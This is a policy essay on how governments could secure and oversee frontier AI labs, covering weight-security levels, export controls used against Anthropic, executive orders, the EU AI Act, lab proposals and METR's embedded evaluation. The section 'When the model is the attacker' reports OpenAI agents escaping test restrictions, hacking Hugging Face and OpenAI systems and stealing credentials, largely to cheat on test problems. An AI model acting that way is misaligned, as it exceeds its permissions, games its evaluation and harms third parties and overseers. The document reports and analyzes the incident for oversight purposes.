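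Researchers would have to change how they work as early as SL3, which forbids full access to a model's weights. Many popular tools for finding errors in a model or studying how it works need that access. Safety researchers would lose time as well, since they often need to look inside a model. At SL4, popular software for building AI systems would probably fail the security review because it relies on so much outside code, and a lab would have to secure it at great effort or write its own.

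The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures that would slow work down. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Some considered limits on outgoing data cheap and very effective, while others considered them useless and harmful to legitimate work. Trials at working labs could settle some of these disagreements, and the mock data centers may provide some of the evidence.

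SL5 could change how labs train models as well as how fast they train them. Labs may want to spread one training run across several data centers, which then have to exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may be infeasible if staff have to carry the data between sites on encrypted drives. They suggest synchronizing the sites once a day, but call the idea speculative. A lab might instead have to put all the chips for a run in one place, which would affect where it builds and how much power it needs there.

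A lab doesn't have to take on all these burdens at once. The Task Force wants labs to start the slow, expensive preparations now but keep working normally until they decide that a model needs full protection. A law could do the same by requiring labs to build suitable facilities in advance and move a model into them once it passed a set capability threshold. Labs would pay for construction early, but their researchers would not have to work under SL5 rules until a model passed the threshold.

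## Can security rules make a takeover unnecessary?

If a law could make labs secure enough, the government might have no need to own them. This substitution argument has three steps:

1. A leading reason to take over the labs is that a hostile state could steal their models.
2. A binding security standard would prevent such thefts.
3. The government could therefore leave the labs in private hands.

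Aschenbrenner, who expects a takeover, writes in Situational Awareness that "security alone is sufficient" to require a government project. He reasons that once someone steals a lab's model, the lab's own caution counts for little, because everyone then depends on how careful the thief is. But better security would not address all his reasons. He also thinks, for example, that no chief executive should have sole command of such a powerful technology.

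*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues from history that large-scale nationalization is costly and that a state can keep its secrets without it. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet the US government mostly buys these from the companies that make them. The comparison is weaker than it looks because stolen model weights, unlike stolen plans for a steel mill, are a finished product that needs only chips to run.

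### What happened in other industries

The second step is harder to judge, because no country has yet required frontier labs to meet a set security level. The best evidence comes from other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), covers American programs that make private organizations follow security rules. The report counts seven programs, although one of its tables lists eight. It also draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at AI labs at the time.

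The table shows how five of the programs work.

| Who must comply | Who sets the rules | Who checks | What violators risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission's inspectors | Fines, public notices, loss of the license |
| Electricity companies | An industry group, with federal approval | The group and a federal regulator | Fines |
| Companies holding classified information | Federal government | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Loss of clearance, prison for deliberate leakers |
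| Cloud companies serving federal agencies | Federal government | Accredited outside assessors | Loss of permission to serve agencies |
| Health care providers and insurers | Department of Health and Human Services | The department, mostly by random audits and investigations | Fines, a public list of breaches, prison in extreme cases |

Regulators rarely use the harshest penalties. They usually give a company a list of failings and a deadline for fixing them.

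Compliance suffered most clearly where companies assessed themselves. The Pentagon at first let its contractors certify that they were protecting sensitive but unclassified information. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without multifactor login and with poor procedures for fixing known software flaws. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment. Health regulators also found unexpected failings when they started auditing organizations that had been assessing themselves. A lab could certify its own security and still be as easy to steal from as before.

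The electric grid is a more encouraging case. After a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry formed a group to set voluntary standards, but some companies didn't fully follow them. The group asked Congress for legal powers and got them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. Congress made the rules binding without taking over the power companies, which is roughly what supporters of the substitution argument want for AI. In 2019, however, federal auditors found that the rules still did not fully cover recommended cybersecurity practices.

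Security rules can also become outdated or expire. The federal government once required high-risk chemical plants to meet 18 security goals and to screen people against a terrorist watchlist. The screening flagged at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. But by 2020, the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for the plants in more than a decade, and in 2023 Congress let the program expire. If an AI security law also expired, the danger of theft and the argument for a takeover would both return.

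None of this shows how many thefts the rules prevented. Companies publish too little about their security for Mitch and colleagues to say which approach protects best, so their findings are mostly about whether companies complied. An AI regulator would at least have fewer companies to watch than the health department, which oversees more than a million organizations and at one point had only 60 investigators. There are so few frontier labs that a regulator could inspect each one thoroughly.

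### What RAND suggests for AI

Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI without choosing among them. They think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers believe the technology is and on whether the market gives labs enough reason to protect it.

In the strictest option, Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator with power over every developer of high-risk models. The toughest rules would cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Inspectors would visit the labs, government hackers would attack them to test their defenses, and labs would have 72 hours to report a serious security incident.

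Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 percent of the lab's annual revenue. For a lab with $50 billion in revenue, that cap would be $1 billion, which its managers might be willing to pay to stay ahead. They would probably worry more about the regulator's power to halt training or release after severe or repeated violations.

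The other options are milder. The government could make good security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies, the industry could run its own certification program, or the two could cooperate on particular problems. Mitch and colleagues expect the strictest option to produce the best security and burden labs the most.

Even that option is too weak to support the substitution argument. Its requirements correspond roughly to SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale, but SL5 is the level meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Mitch and colleagues include SL5 only in the option for labs that sell to the government, and only where a model handles Secret or Top Secret data. A lab could therefore fully comply with the strictest law and still lose its best model to the kind of Chinese operation Aschenbrenner fears.

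### How defense contractors keep secrets

Private companies already hold some of the US government's most sensitive secrets while their shareholders keep ownership. A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and the employees who handle the secrets need personnel clearances, which require a government background investigation. The company must follow detailed rules for protecting the information and report on its procedures. If it fails to do so, the government can end its clearance, which also ends its classified work.

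Security clearances show that a state can impose strict secrecy on companies without taking them over, but the system would not transfer easily to AI labs. Contractors accept the rules in return for government business, and a company that finds them too burdensome can give up that business. A lab that earns most of its money from the public could do the same and keep building models. An AI security law would have to work more like nuclear licensing, under which no company may run a plant without permission.

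Staffing is another difficulty. Only US citizens can get the standard clearance, but AI research relies heavily on people born abroad. A strict citizenship rule would shut many of them out of the most important work, and some might go to work in a rival country.

### Help that only a government can give

Aschenbrenner doubts that any law could make a lab safe from Chinese espionage without the government's own intelligence, vetting and infrastructure. If he is right, a lab at SL5 would depend on the government every day, even though the standard was supposed to keep labs independent.

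One reply is that the government can supply this help as a service, as it already does for some other industries. Mitch and colleagues give several examples:

- Intelligence agencies could tell labs which states are targeting them and how. They could brief employees who hold clearances, or send the lab a summary that leaves out secret sources.
- Government hackers could test the labs' defenses. One federal team spent eight months attacking a civilian agency in the way a capable state would, while commercial tests usually last two or three months.
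- Federal investigators could check staff in sensitive jobs for ties to foreign intelligence services and leave the hiring decision to the lab. These checks could cover foreign nationals, but the government would need new legal authority to carry them out.

The government may not have enough people to vet lab staff and test lab security. The agency that investigates clearance applicants already has a backlog, and cuts in early 2025 reduced the number of federal hackers available for security tests. Labs might also hesitate to let officials into their networks, because the officials could see trade secrets or find problems that lead to more regulation.

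Such services amount to partial state control if the government has the final say. A lab that receives a background report and makes its own decision has only received advice. But if the law requires SL5 and a lab can reach it only with government-approved staff, officials in effect decide who may work on the most capable models. They could also delay approvals for a lab they were in a dispute with, a realistic worry after the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in February 2026. Congress could reduce this danger by giving every covered lab a right to the services, with deadlines and a way to appeal.

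Some state control therefore seems unavoidable at SL5, but it would be much narrower than a takeover. Officials would have power over staff, buildings and networks, while the owners would still decide what to build and whom to sell it to. The argument that security rules could replace a takeover is much stronger for SL3 and most of SL4, where a lab could do nearly all the work itself.

### When the model is the attacker

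A lab can also keep its weights safe and still lose control of what the model does. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and tried to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the restrictions and, without any human directing the attack, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. They were mainly trying to cheat on test problems they could not solve.

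Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's technical account, that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

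OpenAI has a stake in how people understand the incident, but outsiders have examined it too. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also describes the agents as having escaped OpenAI's control. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation on the same day as OpenAI's.

None of this required stealing the weights, because the model did the damage while running on its owner's computers. Some weight-security measures would still help. Completely isolating the model's network would make it much harder for the model to attack another company. Limiting outgoing data would help less, because an attacker can do a lot of harm with far less data than copying a model requires.

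AI agents that collect passwords and gain control of a lab's internal systems could leave openings for a human spy to steal the model weights, even if the agents weren't trying to steal the weights themselves. A security standard that considers only human attackers would miss this danger.

OpenAI responded partly with ordinary security measures, such as stronger isolation, less internet access and tighter control over weights. It also delayed training runs, used more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning, and set stricter requirements for their behavior. A law about weight security would not necessarily require any of the last three.

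A duty to report security incidents would not have guaranteed an early warning either. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was posting messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize how significant this was. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. It would have met a 72-hour deadline that started on July 20, even though the first signs had appeared almost two months earlier.

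The third step of the substitution argument doesn't follow from the first two, because an official alarmed by the incident could want a takeover even if every lab's weights were perfectly safe. Security rules mainly protect the weights, which is the first of the four functions that state control is supposed to perform. Inspectors would also see part of what happens inside a lab, but they could learn exactly who has access to a model without learning what it can do. A regulator that could halt training over poor security would have no power over a dangerous model that the lab guarded well. A common standard would stop labs from gaining time by neglecting security, but they could still race in every other respect.

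## Can the government stop a model without owning the company?

The US government has already stopped a lab's models once, without buying shares in the company or passing a new law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to take two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline for 18 days. But Commerce had to use an export law, which let it do little more than restrict who could use the models. No federal law clearly lets an official stop a lab from training a dangerous model or using it in-house.

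### From a duty to report to an invitation

The reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order gave the government information but no power to block a release, so a lab could report alarming test results and release the model anyway. The duty lasted less than 15 months, until President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His administration called the order's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome," according to PPC Land (2026). Because the duty came from an executive order, Trump could end it without a vote in Congress.

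The Trump administration changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, which alarmed officials and banks. In May the administration made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it assess their models before release. It also drafted an executive order with a voluntary 90-day review period. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI," but the draft ruled out mandatory licensing.

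Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21, with technology executives in the room. He told reporters he canceled because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He reportedly canceled after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. On June 2 he signed a version with a 30-day review, without a ceremony.

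The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

1. The government tests how good a model is at cyberattacks, using classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model."
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."
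3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can fix their weaknesses early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners. Press reports usually described this as a review in the month before public release, so officials may see a model earlier than those reports implied.

But the order says that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory licensing or "preclearance." If the NSA's testers found that a model could shut down a power grid, they could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but the order would not let them block the release. The review also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify for it.

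Labs have some reason to take part anyway. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose analysis PPC Land summarizes, expects the leading American labs to cooperate, if only to head off stricter rules. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted in the same article, worries that careful companies will join and get the government's endorsement while careless ones stay out without consequences. Both are probably right. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, but a voluntary review has the least effect on the developers that most need it.

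The NSA director's discretion is another weakness. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who welcomed the voluntary approach but feared that the government could "weaponize" the process against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. The standard is also hard to write. Vinh Nguyen, also at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that a model may look unremarkable in isolated tests but become a powerful hacking tool once somebody connects it to other software. A standard broad enough to catch such models would overwhelm the few people able to test them.

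A government request can hold a model back even without a statute behind it. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview because the government asked it to. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but a lab that sells to federal agencies and fears new regulation has strong reasons to agree. By late June the company was saying the government's reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Without a fixed procedure, a lab doesn't know how long it will wait or what would satisfy the reviewers.

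### How an export rule took two models offline

The June order gave the government no new power to block a model, but it left existing laws in place. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one of those laws against Anthropic.

His letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any "foreign person" access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was, according to News Times (2026). Export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the rule covered foreign users in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

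The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The department often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

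Lutnick's letter fit the law poorly. It cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, which was an odd basis for a rule that covered everybody, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The essay also questions whether an AI provider exports anything when foreigners use its model. A user in Paris can send text to the model and get text back without ever receiving the weights. If a court decided this was not an export, Commerce would lose much of its power to repeat what it did in June.

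Few people had to agree to the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and that these weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter asking Lutnick about what it called a significant new use of export controls.

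The suspension ended in two stages. In late June, Lutnick decided that Mythos 5 had appropriate safeguards for a list of approved organizations, and he let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Other labs could learn very little from that explanation about what might get a model suspended or how to restore access.

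The letter's one clear strength as a safety tool was speed. Commerce took two leading models offline within hours, although Aschenbrenner doubts that regulators could keep up with AI in a crisis. The shutdown was partly accidental, because Anthropic could have kept serving every American user, including criminals, if it had been able to verify nationality. The letter also didn't prevent the company's American staff from using the models internally or training new ones. A similar letter to OpenAI in July would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were running on OpenAI's own systems.

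Private, one-off orders also make it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. Just Security notes that some suspected the government of targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk in February. Commerce could have addressed that suspicion by publicly describing the threat it saw and the steps that would fix it. Just Security adds that unless the government accepts broader safety rules, private orders like these may be the only tool Commerce has.

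### Promises after the summer's incidents

By then, some labs were asking for binding rules. Two days before the suspension, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had argued that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On September 9, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked Congress to act before adjourning in December. Its requests included common testing standards, independent assessment, incident reports and what Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) calls evaluation gates before deployment. OpenAI admitted that it had previously declined to support some of these measures (NDTV, *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*).

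The White House chose another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the Accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already promised to let in. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor who reports to a board committee could still give directors a reason to delay a model, but the decision would remain the company's.

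In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. Appointing someone to oversee AI gives the labs an official to report bad news to, but it does not by itself give the government legal power to stop a model.

### What the European Union can do

The European Union has such a power over models sold in Europe. Since August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission may do this when a company's documents leave it unclear whether the company is complying, or to investigate a serious risk from one of the most capable models. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface, and to its source code.

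If an evaluation raises concerns about a model, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can first hold talks with the company and make the company's promises binding. A company that refuses access or ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

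These powers have a much clearer legal basis than Lutnick's letter. The act specifies in advance what the Commission may investigate and demand, and companies can challenge its decisions on fines in the EU's courts. But labs don't need approval under the act to release a model, so the Commission might not begin investigating until Europeans are already using it. The Commission's strongest measure is to remove a model from the EU market, and an American lab could still sell that model everywhere else or use it internally.

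The Commission also depends on Washington in practice. In the spring of 2026, before its enforcement powers began, it tried to examine Mythos. Anthropic said it needed the US government's permission to share the model, according to CNBC's sources, as cited by PPC Land. The US government was reluctant to let foreign governments have it. The two sides reached an agreement by June 1. The Commission can now fine a company that denies it access, but if Washington prohibited an American lab from granting that access, the lab would probably obey Washington.

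### Amodei's proposal to block training

On November 30, less than two weeks after his company went public, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law that would go well beyond the June order and the EU's act. He still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable," because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful companies can build it safely.

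Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the five principles in detail:

- Labs would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model for biological, cyber and national-security dangers and for loss of control. Regulators could block its training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
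- Every frontier lab would have to accept embedded evaluators, much as banks accept supervisors.
- A lab would have to wait before a much more capable new model could help build the next one.
- Regulators would stop labs from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The second and fifth principles would give officials powers that they do not have now.

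| Measure | Can officials stop training? | Can they stop use inside the lab? | Can they stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of June 2, 2026 | No | No | No |
| Export controls, as Commerce used them in June | No | Only by foreign staff | Only to foreigners, unless the lab can't tell who they are |
| EU AI Act | Not clearly | Not clearly | Yes, within the EU |
| Amodei's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

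To block training, a regulator would have to judge a model that did not exist yet. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict what dangers a future model will pose, so they expect case-by-case decisions to fail. Amodei's thresholds help a little, because a lab would have to show progress on safety before going further, and regulators would not have to predict a specific disaster. He suggests that a qualified agency set the thresholds but proposes no numbers.

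The most original part of Amodei's plan is a waiting period. Congress would require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to advance the next frontier model, and an agency could extend the wait. In the meantime, people could study the new model and use it for safety work. Labs already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation, and Amodei fears full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement and each generation speeds up the next. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

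Such a wait would limit how quickly one generation of models could follow another and give embedded evaluators and government testers time to work. It would not stop the process, because older models could keep helping with research during the wait, and the new one could join them on day 91 unless the agency objected. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The exemption for safety work is also hard to police, because research that makes a model easier to understand or control can make it more capable too.

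A regulator could check some of this from a lab's computing records, which show which models its staff used and for what, but not from documents the lab wrote for the purpose. The blogger thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they have enough force behind them. He writes that Anthropic has already produced one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. He doesn't know how a law could specify a risk report that would be hard for a lab to game.

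### Limits on capability, and a ban

Hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei worries mainly about models that are unsafe or improve too quickly, while Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. On that view, passing every safety test would not be enough to justify building a much smarter model.

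They suggest that the limits could rise over time as safety measures improve. To pass each limit, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. At the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of text prediction that is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

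Perplexity is easy to measure and harder to dispute than a judgment of "danger," but it only indirectly measures what worries people. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they hack or deceive, especially if one has had more training on those tasks. Labs would also have to test their models on the same text, and none of the models could have trained on it. OpenAI accepts that other evaluations are also necessary and says it will publish its own perplexity results over time.

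OpenAI's plan differs most from Amodei's in who would enforce the limits. OpenAI presents them as shared standards for the industry, and it complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar rules. Publishing scores would help with that. But a company that broke a shared standard would lose only its reputation unless a law enforced that standard.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. According to Common Dreams, Sanders argued that a driver speeding toward a cliff should brake, not merely slow down.

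A ban avoids one problem with Amodei's plan, since a regulator would not have to approve each dangerous model and could not get into the habit of saying yes. It still needs a test for superintelligence and somebody to apply it before a lab builds a superintelligent model. The ban would also bind only the United States, so Amodei's objection about authoritarian states is stronger against this bill than against a short wait, though it would be much weaker if China accepted the same ban.

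The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely. That doesn't mean Congress will choose the strictest version.

### Do the labs want rules that protect them?

Sacks made the best-known case against giving the government these powers. In October 2025, while he was still Trump's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of frightening people to win regulation that would hurt its smaller competitors. Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where companies shape their industry's rules and end up benefiting from them. A large lab can pay for lawyers and testing teams and withstand months of delay, but a startup may not survive the same burdens.

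In September, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson accused AI companies of "asking for barriers to entry" when they sought to coordinate on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He called it "moat digging." After Amodei's November essay, the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei had written pages about how to align AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control the kill switch.

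Supporters of regulation reply that their rules would apply only to the few companies developing the most advanced models. Amodei would exempt smaller developers, and OpenAI says the rules should not restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. In 2025, Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that Anthropic supported an exemption in California's SB 53 for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

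This answers most of the worry about ordinary startups, which build products on other companies' models. It is less convincing for a company that wants to become a frontier lab, because that company would face the full cost of the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. The leaders would already have inspectors who knew them and models that had passed. Congress could reduce the problem by paying for the tests and setting deadlines for decisions, but a rule that makes frontier AI safer will probably make it more expensive to enter the field.

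Amodei's other positions also count against Sacks's charge. He says states should be free to pass stronger laws and that obeying a federal law should not protect a lab from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would be more likely to ask for a single weak federal law and immunity for labs that followed it.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks Anthropic's lobbying fits that description better than Amodei's essay does. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Amodei now says passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts Anthropic will oppose strong bills anyway. He suggests that Congress write the law Amodei describes and see whether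 the company supports it.

Sacks fears that labs will get rules strict enough to shut out competitors, while Bullock fears that the rules will be too weak to restrain the labs. Westover and Sheffield describe a version of Bullock's concern, in which labs carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval." A badly written law could cause both problems by requiring expensive paperwork from every new competitor while giving officials no practical way to refuse an established lab's model.

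## What can evaluators embedded in a lab find out and change?

An official who can block a model needs to know what it can do, and most of the evidence is inside the lab. Embedded evaluators, who work there with nearly an employee's access, could supply that evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to admitting such a team. He wanted it to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished models. He also thought such teams could later confirm that labs are slowing down, if labs ever agree to do so.

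### Six people from METR

On October 15, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information, or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

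Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove certain narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can then object publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed.

These terms are more generous than the labs first wanted. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. That fear has some basis, since a detail about how a lab trained a model can show both how dangerous the next one may be and how a competitor could copy it.

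Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute.
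- In the top tier, evaluators have similar publication rights and near-employee access. METR was the only one there in October.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. The tiers make "independent evaluator" ambiguous. Someone who reads that an outside group found a model safe enough would need to know whether that group could have published the opposite finding.

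OpenAI has moved more slowly than Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that he supported giving evaluators employee-like access. But when METR's team moved into Anthropic in October, OpenAI had only promised a similar arrangement. METR did investigate the Hugging Face attack, but that covered one incident, after the fact. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord, which includes an unenforceable pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge by having an accounting firm visit occasionally.

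### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

The most detailed account of what outsiders can learn inside a lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that work on the assessment began "well before" the embedded program and is separate from it.

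METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research, and whether anything was likely to slow progress down. The answers affect every other tool for controlling a lab, because if each model helps to build the next one sooner, officials have less time to test it, argue about it and act.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.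 It studied the company's records, and Anthropic declined a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

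The interval makes the figure look more precise than it is, because it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not uncertainty about which models to include or how to fit the trend. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Its staff did not all agree on the conclusion, and METR said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look bigger. The index also measures tasks that are easy to grade, unlike much research.

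METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup by October. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, but now they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Staff who prepare experiments faster may still have to wait days for the computers to run them.

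METR saw no strong sign that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its view of these obstacles changed several times as it received more information, so it had little confidence in this finding.

Outsiders could not see some of this. METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* When METR added the newest models, its estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have attributed the change to a single jump with Mythos. The June executive order has government testers examine models before release, so they might never see a model that a lab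 keeps for its own research.

### Checking the company's statements

METR also found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration," Scripps News reported.

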